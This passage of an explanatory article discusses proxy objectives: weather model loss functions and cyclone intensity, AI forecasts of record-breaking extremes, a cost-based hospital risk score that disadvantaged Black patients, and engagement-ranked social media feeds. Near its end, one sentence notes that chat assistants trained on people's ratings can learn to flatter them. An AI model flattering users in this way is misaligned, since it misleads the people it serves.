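This is smallest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score "proper" when, as here, reporting the true probabilities gives a forecaster the best expected result.

This objective needed a small adjustment because the formula slightly penalises small ensembles, and ECMWF trains with as few as two forecasts at a time. A standard correction divides the second term by 2*M*(*M* − 1) instead of 2*M*². But with this correction, if all forecasts except one match the outcome exactly, the last one can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues prevented this by blending 95% of the corrected score with 5% of the original.

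Single forecasts from the squared-error version of AIFS visibly blur by day ten, while those from the CRPS version stay sharp. In Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the new ensemble beats the physics-based one by up to 25% on some measures but does worse on near-ground wind speed measured at weather stations. It also underestimated the heaviest rain when Storm Hans hit the Alps in April 2025, by more than the physics model did. Lang and Magnusson think the new ensemble's coarser grid is one likely cause.

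### The storms that stayed weak

AI models trained on CRPS can still forecast cyclones that are too weak, which suggests that squared error is not the only cause. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested this on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. For storms in 2025, they compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with FGN, a DeepMind model trained on CRPS. FGN forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But it underestimated peak winds in the first days of the forecast about as much as an older DeepMind model did, while the physics-based ensemble came closer.

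The training data probably account for part of this. ERA5 underestimates the highest winds in cyclones, so a model that reproduces it perfectly will underestimate them too. The last stage of FGN's training used newer, more detailed data, but its storms still resembled those in ERA5. A better loss function does not fix this, because the error is in the data that the model is trained to reproduce.

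One remedy is to train on measurements of the storms themselves. DeepMind added a worldwide database of past cyclones to the training data for its cyclone model, according to the abstract reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. For cyclones from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size gave an average of a day or more of extra notice over leading operational models. The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's forecasts in 2025. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, found that they beat every other model that season on both track and intensity, though not for every storm (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

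In *AIFS-TC*, published in August 2026, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues tried an approach that needed far fewer resources. They left AIFS unchanged and used a small add-on to predict its errors. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the add-on in a few hours. One scientist told it the goal, which data it could use and how to judge success, all in ordinary language. Claude downloaded the storm records, devised 112 input features, trained the models and ran the evaluation. Its first solution was too complicated, but when asked, it made a simpler version that worked just as well.

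The add-on estimates how far AIFS will be off in a storm's maximum wind and central pressure, and corrects both figures. It learned from storms between 2016 and 2024, with rapidly strengthening ones counting double. The researchers kept 2025 as a held-out check. These are the average errors in maximum wind for that year, in knots (one knot is 1.85 km/h), over forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead:

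| | AIFS | AIFS-TC | DeepMind | US hurricane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All storms worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| North Atlantic and East Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid strengthening | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The differences between AIFS-TC, DeepMind's model and the official American forecasts are too small to be statistically significant. The official forecasts are at a slight disadvantage because forecasters issue them earlier.

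AIFS's worldwide forecasts were 28.8 knots too low on average, and their average error was 28.9 knots, so nearly every forecast must have been too weak. An error this consistent is easy to correct with the right measurements, which helps explain how a few hours of work could remove most of it. With the add-on, the average shortfall was 1.9 knots. For storms that strengthen suddenly, all three of the better systems, including the official forecasts made by people, were still roughly 20 knots too low.

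The correction changes only two numbers per storm and leaves the wind map as it was, so damage predictions based on that map still use a storm that is too weak. ECMWF has built a prototype. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* shows that the corrected forecasts for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026 closely followed its growth to hurricane strength, while the uncorrected ones stayed too weak.

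Forecasters do not leave the decision to any one model. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists blend several. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

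### Can AI forecast weather it has never seen?

Researchers disagree about whether AI models can predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that current models do this badly. They collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can set many records because it covers many grid cells.

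Zhang and colleagues then compared three AI models, each of which makes a single forecast, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if a soft cap limited their predictions.

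But the squared-error formula predicts much the same pattern without any cap. In the earlier example with *r* = 0.6, the forecast with the lowest possible squared error predicts on average only 36% of the actual departure from normal (*r*² = 0.36). When the weather is three standard deviations above normal, the forecast falls short by an average of 1.9 standard deviations, and at four it falls short by 2.6. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that even an ideal forecast of the average will underestimate events that researchers select because they turned out extreme, and that the shortfall can grow as the selection becomes stricter.

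Testing forecasts only on days when a record fell leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well. To address this "forecaster's dilemma", Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES again performed best.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, whose authors include the lead author of the first study, then scored one set of forecasts for 2022 in several ways. For heat records, the models made very different kinds of mistakes:

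| | Records missed | Predicted records that did not happen | Records predicted for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly predicts the most records but also raises the most false alarms. It generally scores best when only observed records are counted, but does considerably worse than the AI models at longer ranges when false alarms are counted too. The score that includes false alarms is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues also adjusted each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, to remove systematic over- or underprediction. After that, HRES no longer had a consistent lead, and the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information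 about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied a similar adjustment to other forecasts and found that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings.

Which ranking matters depends on the consequences of missed heatwaves and false warnings. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply should prefer the model that misses the fewest heatwaves, even if many of its warnings are false. A grid operator that has to shut down factories at each warning may prefer a model that gives fewer false warnings, even if it misses more heatwaves.

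Ensembles allow a fairer comparison because both kinds of model then produce probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two DeepMind ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The figure for the AI ensembles was 9 to 21%. London's record temperature on 19 July 2022 was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to the AI ensembles' level, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

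The result also depends on which data researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues had used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, on which developers had also tuned the two AI models. When they switched to ERA5, the AI advantage became inconsistent. One of the two datasets contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and the other 622,799, but they have only 317,268 in common. When the researchers used measurements from 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI ensembles were ahead again, but by less, missing 50 to 52% of records compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

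Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also for 2022, with a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four scored 18 to 41% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from giving less probability to records that never happened. When heat records did fall, its forecasts were slightly worse than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting, but a gain from avoiding them is weaker evidence that a model can foresee unprecedented heat.

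The claim that AI models cannot predict temperatures beyond past records looks wrong, at least for ensembles, although most of the evidence against it comes from a single year. The evidence for wind is less clear. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one at the old wind record, but two of those no longer beat it for more extreme winds at longer forecast ranges, and the fourth was worse throughout. When Van Velthoven's team repeated the test of single forecasts for 2020, the ranking for temperature depended on the reference data, but HRES still predicted the strength of record winds better whichever data they used.

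## Hospital risk scores: predicting cost in place of illness

The weather models that made storms too weak were trained partly on data that also made them too weak. Software that picks American patients for extra care had a related problem, although its training data were accurate. The data recorded how much each patient's care had cost, but the hospitals wanted to know who needed the most help.

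*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence. The researchers had access to the inputs, outputs and coded objective of a widely used commercial score, details that makers usually keep secret.

### What the score was for

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes for patients with complex needs. Dedicated nurses coordinate these patients' care, and doctors keep extra appointments free for them. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

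Predicting benefit is hard because it means estimating how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients who need the most care will benefit most. The software's makers also assumed that the patients with the highest future costs need the most care. The score's coded objective was to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The score's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

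Cost was a reasonable target because sicker people generally need and receive more care. Insurers already record every payment, whereas no single number measures health. The programmes also exist partly to save money. Other developers chose cost too, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

### Two equally ill patients

In an invented example, Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions of equal severity. Ann lives near a hospital and sees a specialist whenever her doctor suggests it, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth has no car and can't easily take time off work, so she misses appointments, and her care costs $8,000. If nothing changes, a perfect forecast of next year's costs is $12,000 for Ann and $8,000 for Beth. A programme that enrols everyone with a forecast above $10,000 will include Ann but not Beth.

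Ann's care costs $3,000 per condition and Beth's costs $2,000. If other patients like them follow the same pattern, a patient with *h* conditions costing *k* each will cost *kh* in total, so a patient with a score of *R* dollars has *R*/*k* conditions. A score of $12,000 means four conditions for a patient like Ann but six for a patient like Beth. A more accurate forecast cannot close this gap, because forecasting errors do not cause it.

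A more accurate cost model can make the selection worse. If there are as many patients like Ann as like Beth, a crude model that uses only the number of conditions will predict $10,000 for both women. Each prediction is off by $2,000, but the model correctly ranks them as equally ill. A model that also uses last year's bills can predict both costs perfectly, but it ranks Beth below Ann.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this idea on data from the Obermeyer study. The researchers trained a simple model and a complex one to predict future costs, then checked how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. They concluded that leaving out some predictors can make a score fairer and more accurate about need when developers have only a proxy to train on.

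### What the researchers found

Obermeyer's team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

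The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The paper suggests several reasons, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. It cites a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

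Black and White patients with similar risk scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An ordinary inaccurate model fails this kind of test, and its developers can then look for better data or a better method. For example, the pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals did worse on X-rays from a new hospital. The risk score would have passed a held-out check on new patients, because the check would also have used costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and approved the model.

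Counting the selected patients would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients were much sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. But they made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so the score might have seemed to favour them.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients the score missed. They took a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of patients above the cutoff who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

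The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, came from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict from the previous year's records.

### Training on a different label

The researchers also trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had different labels but the same training method, and none used race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. These are the results for the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

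| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, but it came from a working model. The new model's patients accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which matters more for a programme that saves money mainly by preventing emergencies. A hospital that cared only about savings would therefore have little reason to prefer the total-cost label, and would do best with avoidable costs as the label.

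### The maker's response

The score came from Impact Pro, a product of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company on 25 October 2019, calling on it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the criticism was that the model should have had a different objective.

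Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sells the software, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a news report that the AI Incident Database reposted. It argued that the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide the choice of patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. Doctors did have a say at the hospital in the study, but it made little difference to the share of Black patients among those enrolled, which was 19.2%. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the paper's own test does not distinguish the two figures. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

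After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers agreed to keep working with the company without pay, aiming to put better labels into a future version.

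*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The company's replication largely answers this objection for its own product, since the company had no obvious motive to exaggerate the bias. Makers of other cost-based scores would have to check their own, because the size of the gap depends on the difference in spending between groups.

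### Why diagnoses are an imperfect label too

A count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Beth may have an undiagnosed fifth condition. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this problem in a model that learned to predict diabetes from doctors' diagnoses. Compared with data that included a blood test for everyone, the model underestimated the risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race among the inputs did not prevent this. If doctors also missed more illness among the Black patients in the Obermeyer study, the real gap in health was wider than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

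Statisticians can try to correct for missing diagnoses. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) does so for diabetes among people with and without health insurance. In its model, the threshold for diagnosis can depend on insurance, and the model's predictions matched the true diabetes rates better than those of ordinary regression. But the researchers had to choose the thresholds from prior knowledge, and a hospital that doesn't know how many cases its doctors miss could easily correct by the wrong amount.

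Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who benefits from the programme. Some very sick patients may already receive all the help that nurses could offer, while a less sick patient might avoid a crisis with a few phone calls. Past costs are also a poor guide to who benefits, partly because the programme changes them by preventing some emergencies and adding primary care visits. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that cost misclassified the health of enrolled and unenrolled patients at substantially different rates. Some of that difference may reflect which patients the hospital enrolled.

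### Later audits

Privacy rules prevented Obermeyer's team from publishing the patients' records, so the team released an artificial dataset with similar statistics. Researchers have since used it to develop methods for detecting such faults, but this work adds no evidence about other hospitals.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three labels using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, and found this was enough to identify the least biased one. A hospital could run a test of this size to catch a bad label before it buys or builds a score, provided that someone has thought of a better label to include.

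Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for errors that don't show up in averages. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and sorted the records into "pockets" of patients with similar predictors of illness. The score predicted too little illness in the sickest pockets, which held about a third of the records, and too much in the others. These errors cancelled out, so they detected no overall error.

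Black patients were over-represented in the sickest pockets, where the score underestimated illness for both races. There was also a gap between Black and White patients within pockets. Correcting the predictions for the sickest patients of every race would therefore reduce the disparity but not remove it. The audit found these errors by comparing the score with illness, and Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit against costs alone could not have detected the problem.

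Hospitals have no standard procedure for such checks. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers have published checklists but have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely testing models already in use.

### US rules in 2026

The most direct federal rule comes under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, these range from software to paper flowcharts and include tools that determine eligibility for certain care. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national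 origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The American College of Radiology gave the compliance deadline as 1 May 2025, but warned that changes at HHS had made the department's enforcement plans less clear.

The duty to identify tools would appear to cover the score in the 2019 study, because that score used age and sex. But the duty depends on a tool's inputs, and the fault in this case was in the label, which was cost. A score that used none of the listed inputs could produce the same racial gap if it predicted cost, and the duty would not cover it.

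In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination. The next month it narrowed its separate rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that HHS removed the ban on practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. HHS argued that the ban went beyond the law and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to reduce their legal risk. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but a cost-based score can produce a large disparity without anyone intending it.

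Another change affects what hospitals can learn about the tools they buy. On 28 October 2026, the office that certifies health-records software published a rule that, from 28 December, removes its requirements for managing a decision tool's risks and for "source attributes", which are details of how the tool was developed and tested. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), developers of predictive tools may still have obligations under customer contracts, Food and Drug Administration requirements and nondiscrimination laws.

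## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

The makers of hospital software used cost data because insurers already recorded it. Social media companies have even more convenient data, since their apps log every click, comment and share. They use it to predict which posts each user will respond to, and put those posts at the top of the feed. These responses, called engagement, are a proxy for what people want to see. Engagement also matters to the companies because they sell users' attention to advertisers.

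Ranking by engagement keeps people active. But on Facebook and Twitter it has also favoured angry political posts, and some publishers and political parties say this pushed them to write more such posts.

### How the ranking works

When someone opens the app, models trained on past behaviour estimate the chance that this person will take each of several actions on each available post. The program multiplies each chance *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

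score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Models estimate how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, and the feed combines these probabilities into a score, using a weight for each action. The post with the highest score goes first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten actions, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. The models learn the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights.

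Suppose that two friends of a user have each posted something. One has shared a photo of a new baby, and the other an angry article about immigration. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are the ones Facebook adopted in 2018:

| | Weight | Baby photo | Immigration article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5% | 6% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 2% | 5% |
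| Score | | 1.15 | 1.85 |

The article ranks first, although the user is six times as likely to "like" the photo, because the chance of a comment contributes 1.50 of the article's 1.85 points. If a comment were worth 5 points instead of 30, the photo would rank first, with 0.65 points to the article's 0.60. The order changes when a comment is worth about 6.7 points. A comment earns the same points whether it congratulates the friend or insults them.

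### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced a new ranking in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends, and show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

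Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using the platform.

Facebook staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, into a number. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments to estimate how many more posts people wrote after receiving extra likes or comments, so the weights partly reflected what kept people posting. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message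 or reshare earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a measure of closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The weights therefore scored a long quarrel between friends as a very meaningful interaction.

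The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

### What Facebook's staff found about anger

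In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The following year, the company's data scientists found that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

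Facebook's angry reaction was an ambiguous signal. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show that they disliked something, but each click made Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. Facebook adjusted several other weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not be the only cause of these reductions.

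The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the *Post*'s headline singled out anger when "love" had the same weight and was far more common. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". At five points per reaction, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But angry clicks were concentrated on particular posts, so a site-wide average is a poor guide to how those posts ranked.

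Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down by halving their scores. This worked for most posts, because the average score was a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved.

Another proposal was to reduce the extra points that the ranking gave a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those posts in the spring of 2020. Staff wanted to extend it to other subjects. According to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI (meaningful social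 interactions) to measure whether the feed was good for people, but a material fall in it was now a reason to reject a change meant to improve the feed. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### People adapt to the ranking

People respond to a feed's ranking, so the objective changes the data that the models learn from. This doesn't happen in tumour detection or weather forecasting, because tumours and storms don't respond to predictions.

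Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One list about things white people say received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

One Polish political party told Facebook's researchers it estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. The parties had an incentive to blame the algorithm for their own negative campaigning, but similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. Ordinary users found easier ways to raise a post's ranking, such as commenting with a single full stop, which counted as much as 15 likes until 2020.

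The process reinforces itself. If posts that start quarrels earn points, writers produce more of them. People comment on these posts, and the models learn from the comments to predict more. As with the hospital risk score, a check on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the models predict the comments correctly. As in Goodhart's own cases, people are responding to the target. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models such a loop mathematically and reports a controlled experiment in which personalised ranking combined with a reward for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

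### Do clicks show what people want?

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, defended the company's feed ranking in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). In a passage reprinted in SmartCompany, he compared a feed to a dinner that one partner cooks from groceries the other has bought, and called ranking "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms". Users choose their friends and the pages they follow, and their behaviour shapes what they see next. According to The Independent, Clegg also argued that Facebook has no financial interest in extreme content because advertisers don't want to appear beside it.

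Economists call choices such as clicks revealed preferences, as opposed to the stated preferences people give in surveys. Revealed preferences have an advantage, since people can say they want serious news and then never read it. But people also look at car crashes without wanting to see more of them. Marichal (2021), in *Facebook claims to give us what we find “meaningful”*, adds that Facebook has changed why people talk about politics at all, which, if true, means their clicks are partly a product of the platform.

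Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of them, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings. Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Users wanted these tweets very slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06 SD), but wanted the political ones less (0.18 SD). The results therefore weakly support Clegg's argument for the feed as a whole but contradict it for political tweets.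 The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at only one moment.

A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by sorting about 20 tweets per user by how much the user said they wanted to see each one, then keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and chat assistants trained on people's ratings can learn to flatter them.

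Since this was a simulation, it couldn't measure the loss of engagement. A platform would also have to predict most users' answers, because few users ever fill in a survey or press a "do not recommend" button.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Over three months, the feed did not significantly change affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

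The study was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 SD, so it rules out a big effect of this switch. Engagement ranking could still have a big effect on society, because the study changed only the participants' feeds, while the people and publishers they followed went on writing for the old ranking.

A later experiment on X suggests another reason for the null result. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected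 polarisation.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss its earlier effects. The 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed may also differ in other ways from the rest, since the algorithmic feed was the default.

### Feeds that aim at less hostility

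Other researchers have kept the algorithmic feed and changed what it promotes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After a week with these posts pushed down, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected time on X, likes or reshares, although a study of this size could miss a small drop in engagement.

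The flagged posts also got no more engagement than moderate political posts. Political posts as a whole got more engagement than non-political posts, so ranking by engagement may promote hostility mostly by promoting political posts.

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside other methods on Facebook, X and Reddit. Over six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth. But the effect on the researchers'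 full polarisation index was only 0.027 standard deviations, about the smallest that the 2020 study could have detected.

Engagement changed little. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. This is evidence against the idea that platforms have already found the ranking that holds attention best, and that ranking for any other goal must reduce the time people spend on them. Users did report slightly worse experiences (0.038 SD), mainly with the feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

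The evidence for bridging by itself is weaker than the combined result suggests. Only two of the five feeds reduced polarisation significantly. One added news from reliable sources, and the other promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Promoting such posts without demoting insults and outrage had no significant effect. Showing posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value also had no significant effect on polarisation, and it reduced time on X.

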